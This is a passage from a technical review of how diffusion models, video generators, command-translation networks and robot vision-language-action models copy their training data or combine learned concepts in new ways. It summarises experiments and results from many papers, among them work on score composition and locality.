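and produces something new otherwise. In bits, picking out one of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images takes log₂ 50,000, or about 16. If a patch carries more information than that, it identifies a single training image and the score pulls towards that image alone. Less noise and larger patches both increase the information, which is why the patches have to shrink as the noise disappears. In one example at a fixed noise level, patches 7 pixels wide removed noise best. Patches 15 pixels wide restored a training image perfectly but failed on a new one. The formula applies to these simplified models, and Hunt and colleagues acknowledge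 that it leaves out other tendencies that real networks may have.

### Copying depends on the size of the training set

In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues showed directly that diffusion models shift from copying to producing new images as their training sets grow. They trained pairs of networks on sets of CelebA faces with no images in common, then started both networks from the same noise. With up to 100 faces in each set, each network returned one of its own training images. With 1,000, the results resembled training images but were distorted. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly the same face, and it did not resemble any image in either set.

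This result is better evidence of generalisation than a lack of close matches in the training data. If each network had been reproducing a stored photograph with slight changes, the two should have produced pictures of different people. The result is also compatible with mosaics, since two large collections of faces contain very similar patches. Hunt and colleagues found that local scores computed from two separate sets of images also produced nearly identical pictures.

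Kadkhodaie and colleagues have their own explanation. They found that the networks in effect break a noisy image down into wave-like patterns that follow its contours, then keep the strong patterns and suppress the weak ones. The networks did this even with artificial images for which other patterns would have worked better, which suggests that the tendency comes from the networks as well as the data.

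### New pictures come before copies

The length of training also matters. Bonnaire and colleagues trained U-Nets on 128 to 32,768 CelebA faces, reduced to 32-by-32-pixel greyscale images. They counted a generated face as a copy if, on average, its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

The standard network, with 4 million parameters, produced good faces after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of how many images it was trained on. It began copying training images later, after roughly 300 steps for each image in the training set, which is about 300,000 steps for 1,024 images and nearly 10 million for 32,768. Copying would begin before the faces were good only if the training set had fewer than about 330 images.

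Bonnaire and colleagues found that larger training sets delayed copying even when the network trained on every image at every step, so that each image came up equally often whatever the size of the set. How often the network trains on each image therefore can't fully explain the delay. The researchers' explanation is that the ideal score changes very abruptly between neighbouring training images, while networks learn smooth functions first. Early in training, a network learns a smooth score that is close to the correct one for faces in general, and only much later fits the abrupt changes that lead to individual photographs.

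Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, confirmed on CIFAR-10 that the training time before a model starts copying is proportional to the size of the training set. Larger networks started copying sooner but produced better images before that point. Marion and Wu think it is largely settled why large generators don't copy more, since training them until they did would take far too long. It is still unclear how the network's size, its design and the training process interact.

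Networks' predictions can also become more similar to their training data without copying it outright. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026) found in *Beyond Sample Copying* that with more training and larger models, predictions partway through generation became relatively more similar to training images than to other real images.

### Copies from large generators

Large generators do sometimes copy their training images. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) took the captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 pictures for each, 175 million in total. If at least 10 of the 500 were nearly identical, they suspected a copy and compared the picture with the training images. They found 94 near-copies by measuring pixel distances and raised the total to 109 by checking by eye.

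That is about 3 in 10,000 of the images most likely to be copied, so it doesn't suggest that most of the model's pictures are copies. Most of the copied images appeared at least 100 times in the training data. This fits the formula for the ideal score, in which an image that appears 100 times contributes 100 terms to the sum. But duplication isn't necessary. Imagen, a Google generator, reproduced 3 of 500 unusual images that appeared only once each in its training data, while Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000 unusual images.

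Captions also affect copying. Somepalli et al. (2023), in *Understanding Data Replication in Diffusion Models*, found that duplicated images led to copying when their captions were duplicated too, but not when only the images were duplicated.

A picture can also be new as a whole while containing copied parts. In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023) gave Stable Diffusion 9,000 captions from its training data and compared the results with 12 million training images. About 1.9% of the pictures were very similar to one of those images, and many of these contained a copied object or background. When a prompt described a picture and ended with "Canvas Wall Art Print", the model drew a particular sofa from the training data about 20% of the time, with different art above it. The overall rate of copying may be higher than 1.9%, because the search covered less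 than 1% of the training images, but using captions from the training data may also have raised the measured rate.

The sofa pictures are new combinations, but the sofa in them is a copy. A test that only compares whole pictures with training images would miss the copying.

### A new picture may not be the one requested

Marion and Wu distinguish novelty, which means not copying, from fidelity, which means matching the kind of data the model should produce. A model that outputs pure noise has perfect novelty and no fidelity. Compositional generalisation also requires the picture to show the combination the user requested. The face experiments didn't test this, because the networks started from noise alone and any convincing new face counted as a success.

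The ideal score shows why this is a separate problem. For a prompt in the training data, the sum includes only the images with that caption. If there is just one, a perfect model would return it every time. Real generators sometimes do this, and *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) describes training captions that produce near-identical copies whatever the starting noise. For a held-out combination such as "a blue star", the sum has no terms, so there is no ideal score to learn. Marion and Wu list fidelity on unseen prompts as a question for future research.

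Mosaics explain part of how a blue star could arise. If the training data contains red stars and blue circles, the circles provide patches of blue edge at every angle, but no sharp blue points. The nearest matches for the star's tips would be either blue but rounded or pointed but red. Blue triangles would provide the missing patches, which may be one reason why wider coverage helps, though the coverage experiments didn't test this.

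Even with all the right patches available, the prompt has to steer the score towards blue patches and a star-shaped outline in the same place. If the scene has several objects, the prompt also has to keep the blue out of the other objects, which is easier if each part of the prompt affects only its own region of the picture.

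## How does a model put separate conditions together in one image?

A prompt for a pink sky, a sailboat and a row of bungalows sets three conditions for one picture. A program can combine them explicitly by computing a separate score for each condition and adding the scores. A generator that receives the whole prompt at once has to combine them inside its network, where the process is harder to observe. The explicit method is therefore a good place to start, and the reasons it succeeds or fails also apply to single networks.

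### Adding one score per condition

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models*, derived a rule for adding scores from basic probability. They wanted images x that satisfy two conditions, c₁ and c₂, and began with

$$p(x\mid c_1,c_2)\;\propto\;p(x)\,p(c_1\mid x)\,p(c_2\mid x)$$

This step assumes that the conditions are independent given the image. In other words, for anyone who already has the image, learning that c₁ applies gives no further information about c₂. By Bayes' rule, p(c₁ | x) is proportional to p(x | c₁)/p(x), and likewise for c₂. Substituting these and taking the gradient of the logarithm gives

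$$s(x\mid c_1,c_2)=s(x)+\bigl[s(x\mid c_1)-s(x)\bigr]+\bigl[s(x\mid c_2)-s(x)\bigr]$$

The program starts with the unconditional score and adds the change that each condition makes to it. A weight on each change controls that condition's strength. With a single condition, this is classifier-free guidance. To exclude something, the program subtracts its score, so the network never has to process the word "not".

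*Logical Guidance for the Exact Composition of Diffusion Models* reports that averaging the conditional scores, without the subtraction inside each bracket, works considerably worse than Liu and colleagues' rule.

Liu and colleagues tested the rule on CLEVR scenes, which are computer-rendered images of simple objects such as cubes and spheres. They trained a model on 30,000 scenes of one to five objects. Each scene's label gave the position of only one object. They then had the model generate scenes with objects at one, two or three specified positions.

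| Conditions | Positions: correct (%) | Expected if independent (%) | Relations: correct (%) | Expected if independent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 | – | 60 | – |
| 2 | 59 | 75 | 22 | 36 |
| 3 | 31 | 65 | 3 | 22 |

The relations come from a second model, trained on descriptions such as "a red cube to the left of a blue cylinder". If combining conditions added no errors, the accuracy would be the one-condition accuracy squared for two conditions and cubed for three. Both models did much worse than that, so combining conditions did add errors. Even so, the 31% accuracy for three positions was far better than the 7% of the best earlier method in the comparison.

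### When adding scores fails

The independence assumption is harmless if the image determines whether each condition is true, as it does for an object's position. It is less safe for captions, because people choose what to mention. Someone who describes the colour of a bus may be more likely to describe the colours of other objects.

The rule also doesn't bind attributes to objects. If "red", "cube", "blue" and "sphere" are four separate conditions, an image of a blue cube and a red sphere satisfies all of them, even if the user wanted a red cube and a blue sphere. Each object therefore has to be in the same condition as its attributes. Even that may not be enough, since Liu and colleagues' method produced a red bear when they wanted a bear in a red forest.

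Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025) identified a more basic problem in *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models*. Under the rule, an image that is impossible under any one condition is also impossible under the combination. If every training image shows a single object, each condition gives zero probability to images with two, so strictly speaking the rule can never produce a new number of objects.

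A two-pixel image shows what goes wrong and how to fix it. Suppose one pixel covers the left half and the other the right half, with a value of 1 for an object and 0 for an empty background. In the training data, the object is either on the left, (1, 0), or on the right, (0, 1). With added noise of variance v, the scores for the two conditions are

$$s_{\text{left}}=\frac{(1-x_1,\;-x_2)}{v},\qquad s_{\text{right}}=\frac{(-x_1,\;1-x_2)}{v}$$

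The unconditional score pulls the image towards (w, 1 − w), where w is the probability that the noisy image came from the one with its object on the left. Adding the two conditional scores and subtracting the unconditional one gives

$$\frac{(1-w-x_1,\;w-x_2)}{v}$$

If neither side has an advantage, w is ½ and the image ends up at (½, ½), with two half-faded objects. If the left object becomes stronger, w rises and the score weakens it again, so the image never reaches (1, 1). With nine positions instead of two, the same calculation gives each object one ninth of its full strength.

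Subtracting the score of an empty scene, (−x₁, −x₂)/v, from each condition's score solves this problem. The left condition then contributes (1/v, 0) and the right condition (0, 1/v). Adding both to the empty scene's score gives (1 − x₁, 1 − x₂)/v, which points towards (1, 1), a picture with both objects, though no training image contained both.

Bradley and colleagues found the same contrast when they tried to combine up to nine positions in CLEVR scenes. With an empty scene as the baseline, the method drew several objects correctly before the pictures deteriorated. It failed with the unconditional model as the baseline, often drawing no objects.

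The unconditional baseline worked much better when the training scenes had up to four other objects around the labelled one. These extra objects appear in both the conditional and unconditional scenes, so subtracting one score from the other roughly cancels their effect. This probably explains why Liu and colleagues' rule worked, since their training scenes had up to five objects.

Bradley and colleagues also proved that adding scores works whenever each condition controls its own set of pixels, leaves all other pixels as they are in the baseline, and doesn't affect what the other conditions do. Real scenes only approximate this because objects cast shadows and hide one another, which may be why the pictures got worse as the number of objects increased.

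The separate parts can also be colour channels, the three numbers that make up a pixel's colour. Against CLEVR's grey background, a yellow object differs mainly in the blue channel. Bradley and colleagues could combine a condition for yellow objects with one for blue, cyan or magenta objects, whose blue values are close to the background's. They could not combine yellow with red, green, brown or grey.

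### Noise and the order of operations

Even if the rule describes the right set of final images, ordinary denoising may not produce them. *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (Du, Durkan and colleagues, 2023) explains that denoising needs the score of the combined distribution after noise has been added to it. Adding the separate scores instead combines distributions that have each already received noise, which usually gives a different result.

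Suppose two conditions each give a pixel's value a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and there is no baseline to subtract. Multiplying the two distributions gives a variance of ½, and adding noise of variance 1 raises it to 1.5, so the correct score at a value of x is −x/1.5, or about −0.67x. Adding the noise to each distribution before combining them gives each a variance of 2 and a score of −x/2. These scores sum to −x, which is 50% too strong.

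Du and colleagues' remedy is to take several small steps along the summed score at each noise level, adding fresh noise each time, before moving to the next level. This is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a standard way to sample from a distribution by making many small random moves. They tested it on CLEVR scenes, using the same number of score calculations for every method.

| Positions requested | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
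|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary denoising (%) | 71 | 68 | 66 | 64 | 57 |
| MCMC, same type of model (%) | 79 | 76 | 74 | 71 | 62 |
| Best MCMC method, with a modified model (%) | 92 | 83 | 80 | 77 | 73 |

Du and colleagues conclude that failures to combine conditions come from the sampling method, not the model. This table is weak support for that, because MCMC helped just as much when only one position was specified and there was nothing to combine. Their two-dimensional toy examples are better evidence, because ordinary denoising with more steps still did clearly worse than MCMC using the same amount of compute.

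Another option is to generate samples from combined models and keep only those that pass a further test, as in *Improving Compositional Generation with Diffusion Models Using Lift Scores* (Yu and Gao, 2025).

The order of operations makes no difference when the conditions control separate pixels, because the noise on one pixel doesn't affect any other. Bradley and colleagues proved that ordinary denoising produces the right combination in this case.

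### Local conditional scores

All these methods combine several scores outside the network. Bradley later investigated whether a single network can learn the same structure when it receives all the conditions at once.

The key idea is a local conditional score, in which the score at each pixel depends on only a few other pixels and a few of the conditions. For pixel i, it has the form

$$s(x\mid c)_i=\frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\log p\bigl(x_{N_i}\mid c_{L_i}\bigr)$$

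where Nᵢ is the set of pixels that matter for pixel i and Lᵢ is the set of conditions that matter. The theory of patch mosaics in the previous section limits only the pixels, whereas Bradley's definition limits the conditions as well.

Bradley proved that a model's score is local in this sense exactly when its distribution splits into independent parts, each governed by at most one condition. For a picture with a possible object in each half, the split is

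$$p(x\mid c_1,c_2)=p(x_{\text{left}}\mid c_1)\;p(x_{\text{right}}\mid c_2)$$

The logarithm turns this product into a sum. Changing a pixel in the left half affects only the first term, so the score there depends only on the left half and c₁. Conversely, suppose the score in the left half never changes with the right half or c₂, and the score in the right half never changes with the left half or c₁. Then the logarithm of the probability has no term that links the two halves, so it is a sum of two separate functions and the probability is a product.

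Suppose the training data contains an empty scene, scenes with an object on the left and scenes with an object on the right. A model with a local score learns what each half looks like with and without an object. When it receives both conditions, it draws both objects, although no training scene had two. A network whose score is not local could fit the same data equally well by learning that a scene never contains more than one object.

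The theorem doesn't predict which of these a network will learn. Its exact form also requires complete independence, which real scenes rarely have. But Bradley also proved an approximate version and showed that the approximation improves as noise increases. A model may therefore be able to determine the number and positions of objects early, when the picture is still mostly noise, and add shadows and other interactions later.

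### Drawing more objects than in training

Bradley tested these ideas through length generalisation, which here means drawing more objects than any training image contained. This test is convenient because the researcher controls the number of objects in the training images and software can count the objects in the generated images.

The models were diffusion models with 124 million parameters, trained on CLEVR scenes without captions. They had the same basic architecture but received the positions in different formats:

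- a 16-by-16 grid laid over the image, with a mark for every object
- the same grid with a mark for only one object, chosen at random
- a list of the coordinates of all objects, in random order

The table gives the largest number of objects that each model could draw, depending on how many objects its training images contained.

| Format of the positions | Trained on 1 object | Trained on 1–3 objects | Trained on 1–5 objects |
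|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, every object marked | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| Grid, one object marked | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| List of all objects | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Grid, one object marked, local design | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| List of all objects, local design | – | 9 | – |

To count as successful at a given number, a model had to draw that many objects in at least half of its 1,024 test images and come within two of that number in at least 90%. In the published counts, two of the results for lists don't quite meet this generous criterion. The standard list model drew six objects only 40% of the time, and the local one drew nine only 43%.

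When trained on images with one to three objects, the model could generate up to seven objects with the fully marked grid but only three with the list, although both gave every object's position. This is probably because a mark on the grid already lies next to the part of the image it concerns. With the list, the network has to learn which part of the image each pair of coordinates refers to, and a pair can appear in any slot in the list.

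The model trained on grids with one mark reached only two. It never received two marks at once in training, and up to two other, unmarked objects could appear anywhere, so training did little to teach it to treat each mark as a separate condition.

A fully marked grid doesn't guarantee success either. When every training image had one object, the model drew about one object however many marks it received. When training images had one or two objects, it could draw up to five. Some variety in the number of objects was evidently enough for the model to learn that several marks can apply together.

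Bradley then tested how local the scores were by removing one mark at a time and measuring how much the score changed at different positions. In the successful grid model, the score at each position depended mainly on that position's own mark while the noise was high. In the two failing models, the scores either didn't depend on the marks or depended on several distant ones. At low noise, the scores in all three models depended mostly on the surrounding image and very little on the marks.

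Across a wider range of models, each measured at three stages of training, those with more local conditions also generalised to more objects. In some models, the two properties developed together during training.

### Forcing a model to be local

This correlation doesn't show that locality causes length generalisation. A good format for the positions could produce both, or a network could learn to count for some other reason and become local as a result.

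Bradley therefore changed the model's locality directly. The new version divided each 128-pixel image into overlapping patches, each 40 pixels wide. For each patch, the network received only the marks or coordinates inside it and the patch's position. The program then kept the small square at the centre of each denoised patch and assembled these squares into a full image.

The limit rose from two to nine for the grid with one mark and from three to nine for the list, even though the training images and the information about positions stayed the same. A local model trained only on single objects could draw five, though some merged.

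When Bradley enlarged the patches to the size of the whole image, the grid model failed again. This makes it less likely that some other feature of the patch method explained the model's success with smaller patches. The result is much stronger evidence than the correlation, because the main change was to the restriction on what each part of the picture could depend on.

An ordinary network could wrongly learn that scenes never contain more than three objects, because the training images never do. This network's design makes that hard to learn, because a patch 40 pixels wide covers only part of the scene. The experiment therefore shows that locality can be enough for length generalisation in these scenes, but not that every successful generator relies on it.

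The software also counted objects more reliably than it checked their positions. The local model that used lists often put objects in slightly wrong places, even with three or fewer objects. When Bradley requested nine objects, the local grid model drew ten or more in 31% of the images.

Giving a text-to-image generator a box for each object may improve its counting for a similar reason. Bradley suggests that these boxes make each part of the image depend mainly on the request for that part.

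### Concepts that fill the whole picture

Each condition in these experiments applies to one part of the image. A style such as watercolour affects every pixel, so it can't have its own region. The network might still represent the style and the subject separately, using different groups of numbers in its internal activity.

Bradley and colleagues proved that the rule for adding scores extends to this case. If some reversible transformation turns the pixels into features that the conditions control separately, adding scores describes the right combination, even if nobody knows what the transformation is. But the proof doesn't guarantee that denoising will reach that combination. Yellow should also combine with red under this theory, yet attempts to combine them failed even with more sophisticated sampling methods.

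With SDXL, adding the scores for "photo of a dog" and "photo, with red hat" produced a dog in a red hat. Adding the scores for a dog and a horse gave a strange result, presumably because both prompts determine the main subject. These are single examples, but they fit Liu and colleagues' observation that the objects were usually in the centre of the image when two concepts failed to combine.

Before looking for separate features inside SDXL, Bradley checked whether its conditions were local in the image itself. The prompt asked for a dog, a horse and a cat, from left to right. Bradley removed one word at a time and found that each word had nearly the same influence at different places in the picture. As the theory would suggest, SDXL rarely put all three animals in the right places.

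The next test used 24 single-concept prompts, divided into animals, art styles, foods and accessories. For each prompt, Bradley recorded the network's internal activity at high noise and subtracted the activity for an empty prompt. The cosine similarity between two of these differences indicates how much the concepts overlap. If the network represented every concept separately, the similarity between any two would be zero.

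Inside SDXL, the average similarity was 0.41–0.47 between concepts in the same category and 0.27–0.33 between concepts in different categories. An animal and an art style overlapped less than two animals did, which may help explain why SDXL can combine a subject with a style. The pattern was similar in a model trained on Flickr images, whose captions Bradley had searched for new combinations.

But this is weak evidence of separate features. A similarity of about 0.3 is well above zero, and some of the overlap may come from what any description adds to an empty prompt. In the network's activity, similarity was 1.4–1.6 times as high within categories as between them, but the ratio was also 1.42 in the pixels, where the words had no clear local effect. Even a similarity of zero would not prove that the features were separate, because passing the test is necessary but not sufficient. Bradley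 describes the SDXL results as only suggestive, and did not test whether changing the features changed the pictures.

### Reading concepts from the network

If a network represents concepts separately, a simple program should be able to identify them from the network's internal activity. Redhardt and colleagues tested this in a study of four image generators. They used linear decoders, which predict each concept from a weighted sum of the activity.

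Across the 27 types of prompt, differences in the decoders' accuracy accounted for 49% of the variation in success for FLUX.1-dev, 50% for SDXL, 66% for Stable Diffusion 3 medium and 76% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 medium. These correlations are strong, but they could arise without any causal link if some prompts, such as a request for three animals made of three materials, are harder both to decode and to draw. The same types of prompt tended to be harder for all four generators, which fits that explanation. A vision-language model judged the pictures, so its mistakes also affect the results.

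Redhardt and colleagues proved that if a model succeeds on nearly all combinations, and different combinations require clearly different outputs, then some decoder for the concepts must exist. Being able to decode the concepts is therefore partly a consequence of the model's success, but it is notable that simple linear decoders are enough.

In their experiments with mathematical tasks, some networks received the components of each task as separate numbers. When these networks failed on new combinations, the components were no longer easy to read in their deeper layers. A clear description of the parts is therefore not enough, because the network also has to preserve and use it.

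Changing a model's internal activity is a better test of what causes its output than reading that activity. Park and colleagues did this for size and colour in the experiments on hidden capabilities described earlier. Their results are direct evidence that a model can combine such components in a new way, at least for simple shapes.

### Reusing components of a trained model

Another way to look for separate components is to combine parts of different pictures and see whether the generator can use the result. Lavoie and colleagues trained a diffusion model on images described by up to 512 discrete codes instead of a caption. They could generate hybrids of a jellyfish and a mushroom by taking some codes from a picture of one and the rest from a picture of the other, and they did the same with a dog and a plate of pasta.

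The program averages the numbers for all the codes before passing them to the generator, so the network has to turn a mixture of the two sources into one coherent object. Because the published hybrids are selected examples, they show that this is possible but not how often it works.

Wang and colleagues recovered components from a trained model without using labels for them. Their method starts with one example picture of a held-out combination and adds different amounts of noise to it. From each noisy version, it follows the unconditional score to a probability peak, which is an image more probable than any slight variation of it. These peaks are clean images that resemble the example in some respects. The method selects the peaks that best match different parts of the example, gives each one more weight where it matches well, and uses their combination to guide the generation of new pictures.

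They tested this on coloured handwritten digits, training a model on 120 of the 160 combinations of digit, digit colour and background colour. They then compared its pictures of each held-out combination with real ones. The F1 score for this comparison is high only if the generated pictures both resemble the real ones and cover their variety.

| Method | Coloured digits: F1 (%) | Faces: F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
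| Nearest combination from training | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| Random variation around the example picture | 0 | 20.2 |
| Combined components | 63.0 | 15.6 |
| Combined components, then further training on the results | 76.3 | 24.7 |

For the digits, the combined components worked far better than either simple alternative, so the model's score contained pieces that the method could reuse in a new combination. For CelebA faces, the combined components did worse on this measure than random variation around the example. The pictures they produced resembled real faces of the right kind more often, but were less varied. Further training put the method slightly ahead.

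This is evidence that the trained model contains reusable components, but not that the model combines them when responding to a prompt, because here the example picture determines which components the method finds and where it uses them.

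## Do other narrow systems combine what they have learned?

Researchers have run similar tests on networks that translate commands into actions, video generators that predict how objects move, and models that control robot arms. These systems can also handle combinations missing from their training data, and they usually do better when the training combinations are more varied. But they fail completely on some combinations that look simple, and recombination is not always easier than extrapolation.

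### Translating commands into actions

Lake and Baroni (2017) introduced the SCAN task in *Generalization without Systematicity*. A network receives a command in simplified English and has to return the matching sequence of actions.

| Command | Correct actions |
|---|---|
| jump left | turn left, jump |
| jump thrice | jump, jump, jump |
| jump opposite left and walk thrice | turn left, turn left, jump, walk, walk, walk |

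Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks on a language whose 13 words form 20,910 commands, each with exactly one correct sequence of actions. These networks process a command one word at a time and then produce the actions one by one. The researchers tried 180 network designs and left different commands out of the training data.

| Commands left out of training | Best accuracy on them (%) |
|---|---|
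| A random 20% | 99.8 |
| All longer commands built from "turn left" | 90.3 |
| All longer commands built from "jump" | 1.2 |
| All commands that need more than 22 actions | 20.8 |

The first result is less impressive than it looks. "Jump opposite right after walk around right thrice" was a new command, but each half of it appeared 83 times in the training data. One network reached about 93% accuracy after training on 4% of the commands, probably because even that small sample contained nearly all the halves.

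The difference between "jump" and "turn left" is more informative. The training data contained each command only on its own. But turning left is also part of the answer to other commands, such as "walk left", so the network had examples of that action in many contexts, whereas it saw jumping only as the answer to "jump". Inside the network, the numbers for "run" were similar to those for "look" and "walk", while those for "jump" resembled nothing else. The network had evidently not learned that "jump" is the same kind of word as "run".

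Lake and Baroni then added some longer commands with "jump" to the training data. Accuracy on the rest rose to 38% with eight added commands, 78% with 16 and 88% with 32. This gradual improvement resembles the effect of coverage in image models.

These experiments are now dated, since transformers have replaced recurrent networks in most language systems. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) objected that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) reported a recurrent network that did substantially better because of its design. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), convolutional networks also improved on the original results, but their errors followed no consistent pattern.

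### Training on many invented languages

Lake and Baroni suggested that a network might learn general rules if it was trained in many environments with similar rules. In 2023 they published such a network, a transformer that they said matched or exceeded human performance. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) describe and criticise it in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*.

Each training episode had its own small language of nonsense words. Some words stood for colours, and others were operations that repeated or rearranged them. In one language, "fep" doubled whatever came before it and "gazzer" tripled it. The network received some phrases with their translations into coloured dots and had to translate new phrases. The meanings changed in every episode, so the network had to work them out from the examples rather than memorise them.

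Woydt and colleagues object that the test languages were less new than they seemed. In 179 of the 200 test episodes, the set of operations had already appeared among the 100,000 training episodes under different names. When they ran the published network again, it did badly in some episodes. In the worst one, it got 41% of answers right and often confused "fep" with "gazzer". The only example of "fep" also contained "gazzer" and turned one dot into six, so the network had to infer that tripling accounted for part of the result. In another episode, it grouped the words of similar phrases in different ways for no apparent reason. The phrases were also short, with at most ten words and eight dots.

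The overlap of 179 episodes weakens the claim that the network combined operations in new ways, but the network still had to identify each operation from a few examples. The worst episodes out of 200 are a poor guide to its usual performance, though they show that it did not apply its rules reliably.

*From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) points out that this kind of training turns an unfamiliar problem into a familiar type. Each language is new, but the network has practised learning new ones. The variety of languages therefore matters, not just the variety of phrases within one language. *Compositional-ARC* (2025) has since extended the method to abstract spatial puzzles.

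### Predicting how objects move

Video generators are a closer comparison because many are also diffusion models. For *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained such models from scratch on simulated videos. In the simplest videos, a ball moved at constant speed. The model received the first three frames, which are enough to work out the speed, and generated the rest.

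For speeds and sizes within the training range, the largest model's average speed error was 0.012, which is nearly perfect because the measuring software alone had an error of 0.010. Outside that range, the error was 0.427. Using larger models or increasing the number of videos from 30,000 to 3 million did not reliably reduce it.

To test new combinations, Kang and colleagues used scenes in which a red ball and four other types of object fell and collided. The four types were chosen from eight, which gave 70 possible sets. They held out ten of these sets, and people judged whether the generated videos looked physically wrong.

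| Sets in training | Training videos | Wrong on familiar sets (%) | Wrong on new sets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 million | 3 | 67 |
| 30 | 3 million | 3 | 18 |
| 60 | 6 million | 2 | 10 |

The six sets already included every pair of object types, so training on every pair was not enough. The improvement can't be attributed to variety alone, because the number of videos grew too. The last test was also fairly easy. Each held-out set of four has 16 neighbours that differ in only one object, and at least seven of them must be in the training data because only ten sets were held out. Model size also mattered, since a smaller model trained on 60 sets got 24% of the new sets wrong.

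### Copying the most similar case

Kang and colleagues argue that their models followed the most similar training video instead of learning a law of motion. They trained one model only on fast balls, with some videos flipped so that balls moved in both directions. When they showed it a slow ball moving right, it sometimes made the ball reverse direction. No ball in the training videos did this, but a fast ball moving left may have been the closest match.

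In another test, the training videos contained only red balls and blue squares. When the first frames showed a red square, the model turned it into a ball, and it turned a blue ball into a square. This happened in all 1,400 test cases. Comparisons of other pairs of properties suggested that the model matched colour first, then size, then speed, and shape last.

This training set confounds colour and shape, much like the one that made Okawa's model draw small triangles when asked for small circles. But the video failure is more surprising, because the first frames show the correct shape and no object in training ever changed shape.

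The models could combine whole events more successfully. In some training videos, a blue square moved while a red ball stayed still. In others, the ball bounced off a wall while the square stayed still. A model trained on both kinds of video could show the two objects moving at once. The two events occupy separate parts of the picture, which is also the easiest case for image generators.

### Going beyond the training range

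Later work has reduced failures outside the training range. *What about gravity in video generation?* (2025) found that a fine-tuned video model did much worse when objects were dropped from higher or thrown faster than in its training videos. Further training with rewards based on Newton's laws improved the results.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built the arithmetic of motion into the model itself in *Learning How the World Evolves*. Their network converts each frame into a short list of positions and sizes, s. It gets the velocity v and acceleration a by subtracting successive values, then predicts the next frame from

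$$a_t=a_{t-1}+f,\qquad v_t=v_{t-1}+a_t,\qquad s_t=s_{t-1}+v_t$$

During training, the model only has to learn f, the change in acceleration. Across five kinds of motion, its average position error rose from 0.044 inside the training range to 0.057 outside it, while an ordinary diffusion model's error rose from 0.069 to 0.369.

Much of this success comes from the researchers' formula rather than from learning. A ball moving at constant speed or constant acceleration needs no change in acceleration, so f is zero and the formula gives the right answer at any speed. Collisions need a sudden change, and the error after impact rose from 0.063 to 0.104. The diffusion model's error rose much more, from 0.070 to 0.333. The advantage also varied with the set-up. When one model learned all five motions at low resolution, the gap between its errors inside and outside the range was only about five times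 smaller than the diffusion model's.

*Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) shows that a built-in formula isn't always necessary. They fine-tuned six large, pretrained video models on videos of a hanging lamp swinging as a pendulum in an earthquake. The pendulums in the training videos had effective lengths of 0.81 to 1.51 metres, and the researchers tested two lengths outside that range, 0.70 and 1.76 metres. A longer pendulum swings more slowly, so they could calculate the length implied by the motion in each generated video.

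For three of the six models, the calculated length was always outside the training range and on the correct side. The best model, Wan, had a median error of at most 6.3%, while the nearest training lengths were 14–17% away, so it was not simply copying the most similar training video.

Two models trained from scratch on the same videos made errors about half as large as Wan's on test cases like those in training. But their motion corresponded to a length outside the training range in only 14 to 18 of 36 cases, while Wan's did in all 36. When a scene contained three hanging objects, both models merged them into one, because every training video had a single object in the middle. As with the image models that rotated arrows, a good score inside the training range did not predict success outside it.

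This is strong evidence that video models don't always copy the nearest case, but weaker evidence that they truly extrapolate. The pretrained models may have learned from many other videos of swinging objects, some with longer or shorter pendulums. However, none of the six produced a normal swing before fine-tuning, so they had not already mastered the task.

The study also found that a model called Hunyuan could reproduce a lamp's swing but could not start it from a still picture, which resembles the hidden capabilities of image models. Given a single frame of the lamp held at 60°, the model left it hanging motionless in the air. Given two seconds of earlier motion ending in the same position, the model continued the swing, and the period was correctly longer for larger swings.

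### Robots with new pairs of skills and objects

Many recent robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models usually start from a network pretrained on images and text, so they are not strictly narrow. But researchers can control which demonstrations to use for fine-tuning.

Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) tested this in a simulation for *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*. A robot arm had to pick up a named object from among five on a table. During training, each object appeared in three of the table's five regions, and the researchers then tested the arm with the object in the other two.

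| | Familiar pairs (%) | New pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Picked up the right object | 44 | 0 |
| Ended close to the right object | 100 | 2 |
| Grasped any object | 57 | 31 |

The arm, controlled by SmolVLA, could still grasp things, but it no longer went to the object named in the instruction. The model had probably learned where each object tended to be instead of how to find it by sight. It was trained on 15 object-region pairs, 60% of those possible and easily enough to link every object and region. Small image models often succeed with similar coverage, so coverage alone can't explain this failure.

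Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested new pairs of skills and objects on a real robot in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*. The demonstrations showed the robot rotating a carrot and moving a banana back by 5 cm. The researchers then asked it to rotate the banana. Two existing models, π0.5 and OTTER, were almost perfect on the demonstrated pairs but failed on the swapped pairs.

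A third model, which the researchers designed for this purpose, could transfer the skills reliably. It receives the object's name and the skill's name separately. A frozen vision network uses the object's name to mark where the object is, and the skill's name determines the movement. During training, the researchers also hid the detailed image features half the time, so that the model could not rely on an object's appearance to choose a skill.

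Two demonstrated pairs are too few to determine whether the robot should rotate things when told to or when it sees a carrot. The new design favours the first interpretation, just as Bradley's local design made it hard for an image model to learn that scenes never contain more than three objects.

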